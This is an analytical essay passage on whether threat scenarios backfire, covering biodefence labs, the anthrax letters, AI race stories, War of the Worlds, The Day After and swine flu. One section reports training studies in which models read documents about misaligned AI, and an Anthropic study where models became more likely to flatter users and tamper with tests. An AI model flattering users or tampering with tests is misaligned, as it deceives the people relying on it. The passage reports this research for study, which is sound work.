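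Secrecy has risks too. In 2013, researchers thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also made it harder for other scientists to develop a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, they found that at least one existing antitoxin did work. Bostrom adds that an enemy who notices someone hiding information may conclude that the information is valuable.

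Whether a warning does more harm than good depends on how much it encourages attackers and how much it helps defenders. Suppose that a terrorist group has a 2% chance of attempting an attack, that an attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10.

Now suppose that a public warning raises the chance of an attempt to 3%, but also persuades hospitals to prepare, so that a successful attack would kill only 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

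0.03 × 0.05 × 5,000 = 7.5.

The warning has made an attack more likely but still left people safer. If it had raised the chance of an attempt above 4%, it would have made things worse. Nobody has figures like these for the warnings of the 1990s, so the al-Qaeda message can't show that officials should have kept quiet.

### Aum Shinrikyo and science fiction

Fox, who wanted science fiction writers to help the government imagine threats, describes a case where fiction seems to have influenced terrorists. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, borrowed from Japanese animation, computer games and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In the novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts the collapse of civilisation and gathers its best minds in a secret society that will rebuild it. Asahara saw himself as a real-life Seldon. He claimed that he could see the future, recruited talented scientists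 and expected his followers to rule after a coming apocalypse.

This is weaker evidence than the al-Qaeda message. Asimov's novels were not warnings about nerve gas, and Seldon wants to preserve civilisation. Asahara also drew on Buddhism, Hinduism, Taoism and yoga, and Fox himself partly attributes the turn to violence to the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 elections. His account relies on a 1999 Library of Congress report, and we can't determine from it what Asahara would have done if he had never heard of Asimov.

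Fox also finds that science fiction fans, like the members of many terrorist groups, are mostly young, educated, middle-class men, but so are the members of many university chess clubs. Asimov's novels may have given Asahara a flattering way to describe his organisation, but Fox's account doesn't show that they gave him the idea of killing people.

### Do biodefence laboratories add risk?

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US government responded by spending heavily on research into dangerous microbes, much of which has to take place in high-containment laboratories, those rated biosafety level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4). BSL-3 laboratories handle microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous ones,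 such as Ebola.

According to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*, the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Keith Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, told Congress that the growth was partly a response to new infectious diseases, so terrorism does not explain all of it.

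This is good evidence about the side effects of preparing for a threat, but not about the effects of telling stories. Officials had taken part in exercises about imaginary attacks, such as Dark Winter in June 2001, but laboratory construction sped up after a real attack.

#### What the auditors found

Rhodes worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Two years after his testimony, GAO examined the subject again in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). Several agencies had each decided how many laboratories they needed, and Congress had provided money through several separate budgets. More than seven years after the letters, GAO could not find any projection of future needs based on an assessment of government-wide requirements.

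Oversight depended partly on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own accidents. GAO found that nobody had evaluated how well the programmes for checking whether staff were trustworthy worked. CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* notes that the country also had no national standards for building and running these laboratories. In 2013, GAO reported that still no single agency was responsible for assessing how many laboratories the country needed.

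A laboratory that reports an accident risks bad publicity and the loss of its permit, so self-reporting is a weak safeguard. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a biodefence laboratory. The university did not tell the CDC until the following year, after an outside group asked for its records.

CDC laboratories also had accidents in 2014, when they potentially exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax and sent out a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the CDC then stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials until a committee could review its procedures. The accidents show that safeguards failed, but because no one fell ill, they don't show that many people were likely to die.

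More laboratories mean more opportunities for accidents, even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose that every laboratory has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, and that accidents are independent. The chance of at least one somewhere in the country would be

1 − 0.999⁴¹⁵ ≈ 34%

with 415 laboratories, and

1 − 0.999¹³⁶² ≈ 74%

with 1,362. The 0.1% is invented, and newer laboratories may be safer than old ones. On the other hand, an expansion requires many new employees, who tend to make more mistakes. Without complete records of accidents, GAO could not say how the overall risk had changed.

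#### Who sent the anthrax letters?

The FBI eventually concluded that the danger had come from inside the biodefence programme. In August 2008 it announced that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins had killed himself a few days earlier, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and said he had acted alone.

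The anthrax in the letters contained several rare mutations, and the FBI traced the same combination to a flask in Ivins's care. Investigators also cited the unexplained hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. They suggested that he was worried about the future of the anthrax vaccine he worked on and wanted to revive support for it. If they were right, he staged a threat to get money for a vaccine against it.

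The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request. Its 2011 report found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that it did not support this as strongly as the government had claimed. It also concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the investigation or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

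No court ever tested the case against Ivins. Investigators had earlier spent years on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who turned out to be innocent and received a settlement worth $5.8 million. Ivins is still the most likely culprit on the public evidence, but his guilt has not been established.

If the FBI was right, the only fatal anthrax attack in American history came from a programme meant to protect people from anthrax. The large expansion came later, so it did not cause the attack. But it gave many more people access to dangerous microbes, and no one had shown that the checks on those people could identify someone like Ivins.

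#### The benefits of the laboratories

The laboratories also do useful work. GAO says their purpose is to develop countermeasures for people and animals and to study the risks microbes pose to health, food and the economy. Biodefence money helped pay for new anthrax treatments and for the first drug American regulators approved for smallpox, in 2018. That drug may still have been worth developing even though nobody has needed it in a smallpox attack.

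The benefits extend to natural diseases. When COVID-19 appeared, scientists generally needed a BSL-3 laboratory to grow the virus or test vaccines on infected animals. Many such laboratories existed because of worries about terrorism. A country without them would have had fewer opportunities for accidents and a slower response to the pandemic.

GAO's criticism was therefore that nobody had worked out how many such laboratories would be enough, not that the country should have had none. The first few may allow research that would otherwise be impossible, but the thousandth may add little except another place where something can go wrong.

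Other governments may also misread defensive research. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows such research, but a foreign observer may be unable to tell whether scientists are studying a microbe to make a vaccine or a weapon. A rival that suspects a weapons programme could start its own, much as Soviet leaders built more missiles partly in response to American ones. This worry is reasonable, but such fears are hard to document while the programmes are still secret.

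### Can a story about an AI race encourage one?

Critics say two widely read works about AI encourage the race they describe, though the works make very different arguments. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and expected the government to take charge of the effort.

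Aschenbrenner encouraged competition deliberately, because he thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to make AI safe and a close race would not. A critic has to show that this is bad advice, perhaps because China would respond by speeding up until the lead disappeared. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI, so he has a financial interest in the future he predicted, as Citrini had in the one it predicted.

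*AI 2027* is a story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, one of whom summarises the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI systems that write software speed up AI research, and by early 2028 this produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China steals the leading American model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and the two countries race. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to make their systems safer.

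Critics object that readers will remember AI-2027's thriller about China better than its argument about safety. AI-2027 partly anticipates this objection in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, where the authors say they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events do not happen. A defender adds that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. The critic replies that someone can leave a company over one serious disagreement and still share most of its assumptions.

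The authors' intentions don't determine whether their scenario does harm, since a rumour can ruin a bank even if the person who started it wanted the bank to survive. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors made their aims explicit by calling for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check what they were doing.

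#### When a belief about a rival matters

A scenario can start a race only if leaders' choices depend on what they expect their rivals to do. Suppose that a government rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. It gives 10 to both countries slowing down, 7 to racing alone, 4 to both countries racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. If the rival will slow down with probability q, the average value of slowing down is 10q, and the average value of racing is

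7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q.

Slowing down is better if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A frightening story that lowered the government's estimate of q from 65% to 50% would lead it to race. If the rival reasoned the same way, both would get an outcome worth 4 instead of 10. A deal that let each side check on the other could raise q and have the opposite effect.

But the answer changes if the government would rather win alone than have both countries slow down. If it rated racing alone at 12, racing would be the better choice however likely the rival was to slow down. In that case a story about a race could not cause one, because the government would race anyway. Much of the dispute about these scenarios depends on which preference the leaders of the United States and China have.

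Readers can also draw different lessons from the same story. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to its *AI 2027* scenario describes a video host who thought the scenario underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. Someone who agreed with him might want to race harder, while someone else might conclude that neither side could win safely and that a deal was urgent.

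#### Have officials acted on these stories?

At least one senior official has read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance discussed it with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer reflects the worry in the calculation above, and shows that a reader can take the scenario seriously and still doubt that slowing down is possible. But Vance did not say that he got this worry from the scenario, and American politicians had been worrying about Chinese technology for years.

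*Situational Awareness* may have had more direct influence, since Aschenbrenner wrote it partly for people in Washington. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as people. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison five months earlier. He may have influenced the recommendation, but the commissioners could have reached the idea without him, since people have long compared AI to the atomic bomb.

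The race was also under way before either work appeared, so neither could have started it. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*. The two works may still have persuaded some people to speed up the race and others to try to stop it. To tell which effect was larger, we would need memos or minutes in which officials or executives cited one of the works as a reason for a decision.

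### Can stories about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous?

Language models first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Companies then train them further to be helpful assistants, which is called post-training. The pretraining text includes novels, news articles and research papers in which AI systems lie to people or seize power. A model that has learned from this text how an AI usually behaves might behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it.

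*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Models that saw extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training made these differences smaller but did not remove them.

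This design is much better than anything available for the al-Qaeda message or the AI race, because the researchers controlled what the models read and could compare otherwise similar models. The study is good evidence that text about AI can affect how a model behaves.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. They wrote one set of documents claiming that the company's model Claude often does this, and another claiming that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and sometimes tried to tamper with the tests. Further training of the kind companies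 use removed the worst behaviour, but some smaller effects remained.

Neither experiment shows that a published threat scenario has made a commercial AI system dangerous. The researchers used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, while a real scenario is a small part of what a model reads. Suppose that *AI 2027* contains 50,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and that a model trains on 15 trillion. Even if copies and discussions of the story took up 10,000 times its length, they would make up only

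(50,000 × 10,000) ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.003%

of the training text. That small share doesn't prove the story has no effect, because it may be a larger part of what the model reads about AI in particular. But it is a reason to doubt that removing one scenario would make much difference.

The models in Tice and colleagues' study were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger model might be better at recognising that a story is fiction, or better at learning from it how a deceptive AI would act. Researchers also choose test questions that are likely to reveal problems, so a model with a misalignment score of 45% wouldn't necessarily misbehave 45% of the time in ordinary use.

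The results give developers alternatives to asking people to stop publishing warnings. They can add text about AI systems that behave well, or leave some of the darker material out of pretraining. But a model that knows little about how AI might deceive people may be less useful to researchers trying to prevent that deception.

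## Do frightening scenarios spread public fear?

"Public fear" can mean that people think a danger is more likely, that they worry about it more, that they panic, or that they demand action from the government. These don't always go together, so we can learn little about panic from a survey that finds more worry. Someone can think a nuclear war is likely and rarely worry about it, while someone who loses sleep over it may never write to a politician.

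### The "War of the Worlds" broadcast

On 30 October 1938, the American radio network CBS broadcast a play by Orson Welles about a Martian invasion of New Jersey. Much of it was presented as news reports interrupting dance music. Listeners were used to such interruptions, because real news had often interrupted programmes during that autumn's war scare in Europe. CBS announced four times during the play that it was fiction.

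The next morning, the New York Times reported that "a wave of mass hysteria" had seized thousands of listeners. According to the article, which Snopes quotes, more than twenty families on one block in Newark rushed outside with wet towels over their faces to escape what they thought was a gas attack. People still tell the story this way. Krugman repeated it in February 2026, when he compared the reaction to the Citrini memo with Americans packing churches and fleeing their homes.

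The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them took it for news, and 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed. A reviewer in Time's *Radio* then described 1.2 million listeners who had run for the exits, looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. But in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011), W. Joseph Campbell of American University points out that Cantril estimated how many people felt frightened, not how many acted on it, and that even by Cantril's count most listeners were not upset.

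The count may also be too high. A ratings company found that 2% of the people it surveyed that evening were listening to Welles. In a country of about 130 million, that would be 2.6 million people, less than half of Cantril's figure. Ratings were imprecise in 1938, but Cantril's figure relied on a survey taken six weeks after the broadcast. By then people had read about the panic in newspapers, and some may have wrongly remembered hearing the play.

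Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, used archives to trace how Cantril's study began. In the weeks after the broadcast, his colleague Herta Herzog interviewed frightened listeners at length, and the research group used her 30 interviews to help win a $3,000 grant. Such interviews can help explain why people were frightened. Herzog noticed, for example, how much depended on whether listeners checked the story against other evidence. But interviews with frightened listeners can't show how common fright was.

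#### Did anyone panic?

Cantril's own researchers found little sign of panic over the *War of the Worlds* broadcast. They checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock and found it was false. Six New York City hospitals had no record of any patient brought in because of the broadcast. Socolow adds in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that calls to the police rose in only a few places, and that a famous picture of a farmer waiting for the Martians with a gun was staged for Life magazine.

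Pooley and Socolow (2018) write in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* that, on a generous reading of the evidence, fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough to run outside. The twenty families in Newark probably included more people than that, so the newspaper and the historians can't both be right. The hospital checks are a reason to trust the historians more, although people can run into the street without needing a doctor.

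Some listeners were afraid. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 letters that people sent to Welles's theatre company and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio. WARC reports that almost 75% came from people who felt no fright, which leaves roughly a quarter who may have felt some. Letter writers are not a representative sample, so we can't apply these shares to the whole audience. Many of the frightened listeners had tuned in late, and a large share of those thought the invaders were German.

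Campbell thinks newspapers were glad to embarrass radio, which was competing with them for news and advertising. That gave them a motive to exaggerate, but haste may explain as much. The news agencies had a few hours on a Sunday night to collect scattered anecdotes, and editors across the country turned these into reports of a national panic.

Schwartz argues in *America's original fake-news outrage* (Salon, 2015) that newspaper reports of panic disturbed many more people than the play did, because the reports suggested that radio could make a whole country lose its mind. Senator Clyde Herring of Iowa promised a law to have an FCC office review scripts, though his main concern was violent children's programmes. One father who complained to the FCC called the play "Martian Adventurers" and had apparently never heard it. The FCC did not file an official complaint against CBS.

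### "The Day After"

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, when ABC showed it on 20 November 1983. It follows people in and around Kansas City before, during and after a Soviet attack. Viewers knew it was fiction, so the film is a better test than Welles's play of whether an ordinary threat scenario spreads fear. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would change public opinion, and supporters of President Reagan's arms policy feared it would.

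William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast of the television film *The Day After*. In *Before and After The Day After* (1986), they reported almost no change in public opinion on nuclear war or arms policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found somewhat larger effects in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), but these were clearer in how much people thought and worried about nuclear war than in the policies they supported.

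The effect may have been this small for several reasons. Most Americans already told pollsters they favoured a freeze, which left few people to persuade. They had also lived with the idea of nuclear war for decades, so the film may not have made it much easier to imagine. Some people may have changed their minds before the first interview, because ABC had publicised the film for weeks. After the film, the network broadcast an interview with the secretary of state and a debate among public figures, so the later surveys also measured the effect of these broadcasts.

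These surveys show that a film can upset a very large audience without changing what viewers want the government to do.

### Warnings about AI

Some researchers and campaigners worry that talk of an AI catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. This resembles the complaint that "cyber Pearl Harbor" stories distracted officials from ordinary crime. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the worry about AI in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

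Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about what individuals think, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a committee that spends its morning on extinction has less time that day to discuss discrimination.

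#### A public event at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them.

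The median estimate rose by just one answer range, from "40–60%" (midpoint 50%) to "60–80%" (midpoint 70%). The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most often, as the figures from Kestin and Soares show:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
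|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could have raised their confidence too. Only two of the self-described experts changed their estimates, so the fall in the last row may be due to chance.

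The audience was not typical. People had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of the 180 who came answered both surveys. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. The study also had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions after a talk on another subject. Some participants may have raised their estimates because they could tell what answer the speaker hoped for, although the surveys were anonymous. Soares also had an interest in the result because he was both the speaker and one of the authors.

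#### Does the wording matter?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a different suspicion, that describing AI as if it were human makes people misjudge it. They analysed survey answers that 815 Americans gave before and after reading several pages about AI. Most participants read one of two versions of neutral articles. For instance, they read either that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

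The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of AI they described, the evidence on 12 of the 13 measures favoured both wordings having similar effects, and the last was unclear.

Another 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that its power might soon rival that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong. Under the researchers' statistical model, the answers were about 147,000 times as probable with a shift in opinion as without one. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

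Other opinions changed less than we might expect. The results didn't show clearly whether readers had become more afraid of losing control of AI, and the evidence favoured no change in their views on whether AI would replace human workers. So even an openly frightening text doesn't necessarily make people more pessimistic about every aspect of its subject.

The researchers left out people who failed a reading test, so the effect may be smaller among those who only skim such articles. People were randomly assigned to their texts, but the result for the frightening articles comes from comparing the same readers' answers before and after reading, so filling in the survey twice could account for part of the change.

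#### How long does the effect last?

None of these three studies followed people long enough to tell whether any effect lasts. At Harvard, the second survey came right after the event, about an hour after the talk began. Hou and colleagues asked their questions in one session, and Hoes and Gilardi asked theirs shortly after people read the headlines. A shift that lasts an hour could still matter if someone votes or donates in that hour, but it wouldn't be lasting public fear.

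*The Path Well Taken* (Burns, 2009) describes simulations in which fear rises quickly after a terrorist attack and fades slowly. In one series of American polls, almost half of those asked in 2001 strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if this intruded on some people's rights and privacy. Two years later, 30% still did. But these people had watched television coverage of a real attack that killed thousands, and then heard about terrorism every week. Fear that comes from a scenario may fade much faster if nothing renews it.

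### How fear can grow without new evidence

Frightened people can reinforce one another's fear. Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how this happens in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It begins when someone makes a danger vivid, perhaps by describing a sick child. People who hear the story can recall the danger more easily, so it seems more likely to them, and some repeat the story. Others have no opinion and assume that so many worried people must know something. People with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem heartless. Journalists and politicians respond to the apparent agreement, which makes the danger even easier to recall, and the cycle repeats.

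This may require little evidence. Suppose a rubbish dump is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each neighbour makes a private observation that points to the right answer 60% of the time. The neighbours announce their conclusions one by one, without giving reasons. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree with them even if her own observation suggested the dump was safe, since two observations outweigh one. The same is true for the fourth neighbour and everyone after him.

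If the dump is in fact safe, the chance that the first two neighbours are both wrong is

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%.

In that case the whole street ends up afraid because of two mistakes, even though nobody was foolish. A hundred neighbours who compared their observations directly would almost certainly get it right. Likewise, if the dump is dangerous, there is a 16% chance that the first two neighbours see nothing wrong and everyone else follows them. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that cascades can also lead people to ignore a danger, and that some do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

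#### Love Canal

Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. In the 1940s and early 1950s, a chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal there. It later sold the land to the local school board for one dollar, and a school and houses were built on and around the site. In the late 1970s, chemicals seeped into basements, a local newspaper investigated, and Lois Gibbs, whose son attended the school, organised her neighbours.

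In August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency at Love Canal and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave the area nearest the canal. The state soon bought the closest houses. In May 1980 the federal government released a small study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had no proper comparison group, so nobody could tell whether 11 was high. Within days, angry residents held two federal officials captive for several hours, and President Carter declared an emergency that helped hundreds more families move. That December, Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste across the country.

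Kuran and Sunstein thought that people were far more afraid than the evidence justified. In their view, Gibbs and other campaigners kept the story in the news, sceptics risked looking callous, and politicians funded an expensive national programme although researchers had not shown that the waste had seriously harmed residents' health.

Tests had found toxic substances in residents' homes before most of the country had heard of Love Canal, so part of the fear was a response to new evidence. Later state studies found no clear rise in cancer overall. They found some signs of low birth weight and birth defects, but the numbers were small. Many families also owned houses they could no longer sell, so they had good reason to demand help even if the risk to their health was low.

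The theory also has the problem that we can describe any rapid spread of concern as a cascade, even when people are learning about a real danger. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how many people had looked at the evidence themselves and whether they changed their minds when better evidence arrived. Kuran and Sunstein had little such information about Love Canal. The chromosome study is their best case, because a weak result had a large political effect in a few days.

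### Is panic common?

Sociologists who study disasters have looked for panic since the 1950s and have seldom found it. By panic they mean frantic flight in which people stop caring about others and often make their own situation worse. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, concluded that panic is rare and usually brief, and that it tends to occur when people believe they are about to be trapped but still see a way out.

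In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied statements from survivors and found that guests had mostly left in an orderly way, often with family or friends, while staff led many of them out. Pushing and climbing over others happened mainly near the end, close to exits that were almost blocked. Survivors may have left out their own worst behaviour, and those who died could not give statements. But researchers have found similar behaviour in other fires, in earthquakes and after bombings.

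A threat scenario describes something that hasn't happened yet, so it gives people even less reason to run. The harm is more likely to come from calm decisions than from panic. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and Burns cites an estimate that fear cut demand for air travel by up to 30%. Some people drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year. Other researchers have reached different totals, and it is hard to separate the effects of fear from those of a weak economy and longer airport queues.

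#### Officials who fear panic

Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials' fear of panic can do more damage than the public's behaviour. An official who expects people to panic may keep information from them or treat them as a threat.

New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is a common example. Newspapers and television reported widespread murder and sniper fire, and officials repeated the stories. Most turned out to be false or greatly exaggerated. On the third day, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Looting did happen, some of it by people who needed food and water, so sending some police was reasonable. But people were still trapped in flooded houses, and we don't know how many of them the officers would have reached.

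Fear of causing panic can also lead people to keep quiet about a real danger. In March 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play down the coronavirus because he didn't want "to create a panic". He was also running for re-election that year, so he may have had other reasons. But his explanation seems plausible largely because so many people believe that the public panics easily, and the story of Welles's broadcast helps to sustain that belief.

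### Does concern become a demand for action?

At Harvard, 93% of those surveyed agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. That is a real increase, but ticking a box takes little effort, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone would pay higher taxes, change their vote or write to a member of Congress. The readers who lost confidence in safety testing in Hou and colleagues' experiment might want stricter rules, or might decide that rules are useless. Frightened people who don't know what they can do about a danger may also stop thinking about it.

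The people of Love Canal turned their fear into demands and got much of what they asked for. But they lived next to the waste, had organised a campaign, and wanted something specific that the government could provide. Few people who watch a film about a distant danger are in that position. New American nuclear missiles began to arrive in West Germany as planned three days after ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war.

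A scenario could still matter if it frightens one powerful person. Reagan had watched the film at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He added that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, so supporters and opponents of his arms policy could both have found their own view in the entry. Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, including those in West Germany, and some people give the film part of the credit. But Reagan had hated the idea of nuclear war for years, and the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

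## When is preventive action taken too early?

Officials who find a scenario convincing may act before they need to, even if the public hasn't asked for anything. To tell whether waiting or a cheaper step would have been better, we first need a rule for when acting is better than doing nothing. It is better if

probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of acting.

Suppose that a disaster would cost 1,000 (in millions of dollars, say), and that acting now costs 10 and would prevent half of the loss. Acting is worthwhile if

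p × 1,000 × 0.5 > 10,

which means that the probability p must be above 2%.

Now suppose that the true probability is 0.5%, but a vivid story makes it feel like 3% to the official in charge. She expects to gain (0.03 × 500) − 10 = 5. The real expected result is

(0.005 × 500) − 10 = −7.5.

The story leads her into a bad decision only because the threshold of 2% lies between the two probabilities. If acting cost 2, the threshold would be 0.4%, and she would be right to act even without the story. If acting cost 20, the threshold would be 4%, and she would refuse even after reading the story.

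### Waiting for a sign

The official may also be able to prepare cheaply now and take the costly step only if an agreed sign appears, which is called staged commitment. Suppose that she pays 1 now for plans and supplies, and another 10 only if the sign appears. Because she starts late, she can prevent only 40% of the loss. If the sign appears whenever the disaster is coming and never otherwise, her expected result at a probability of 0.5% is

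0.005 × (400 − 10) − 1 = 0.95.

The table compares her choices.

| Choice | Result if the probability is 0.5% | Result if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | −7.5 | 5 |
| Wait for a sign, 40% still preventable | 0.95 | 10.7 |
| Wait for a sign, 10% still preventable | −0.55 | 1.7 |

When 40% is still preventable, waiting for the sign is the best choice at both probabilities, so the official doesn't have to work out whether the story has misled her.

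As the last row shows, however, she should act at once if the probability really is 3% and a late start would prevent only 10% of the loss. At that probability, waiting is better only if a late start could still prevent more than about 21% of the loss.

The sign also has to be reliable. If it failed to appear before half of all disasters, the result in the third row at 3% would fall from 10.7 to 4.85, slightly worse than acting at once. False alarms cost money too. If the sign appeared 10% of the time when no disaster was coming, the small gain at 0.5% would disappear.

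### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with what looked like ordinary flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the CDC found that he and three others had caught swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses official files and interviews to reconstruct what the government did next.

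The discovery worried the CDC because people usually caught swine flu from pigs, but these men had apparently caught it from one another. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. Few people under 50 were likely to have immunity to it. Experts also believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans.

Other evidence was reassuring. By March, doctors had looked for the virus elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other human outbreak. At Fort Dix, an ordinary flu strain, A/Victoria, had become dominant. Swine flu had been mild when it last circulated in people, in the 1920s. But nobody could tell whether the virus had died out in people or was spreading unnoticed and would return in the autumn.

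#### From "possibility" to "will"

On 10 March, the CDC discussed the problem with its outside advisers on vaccines, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Most of those present seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't state these figures at the meeting, so nobody could challenge them.

The warnings grew stronger as they moved up the government. On 13 March, the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility". He cited the deaths of 1918 but didn't claim the new virus would be as deadly. Two days later, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

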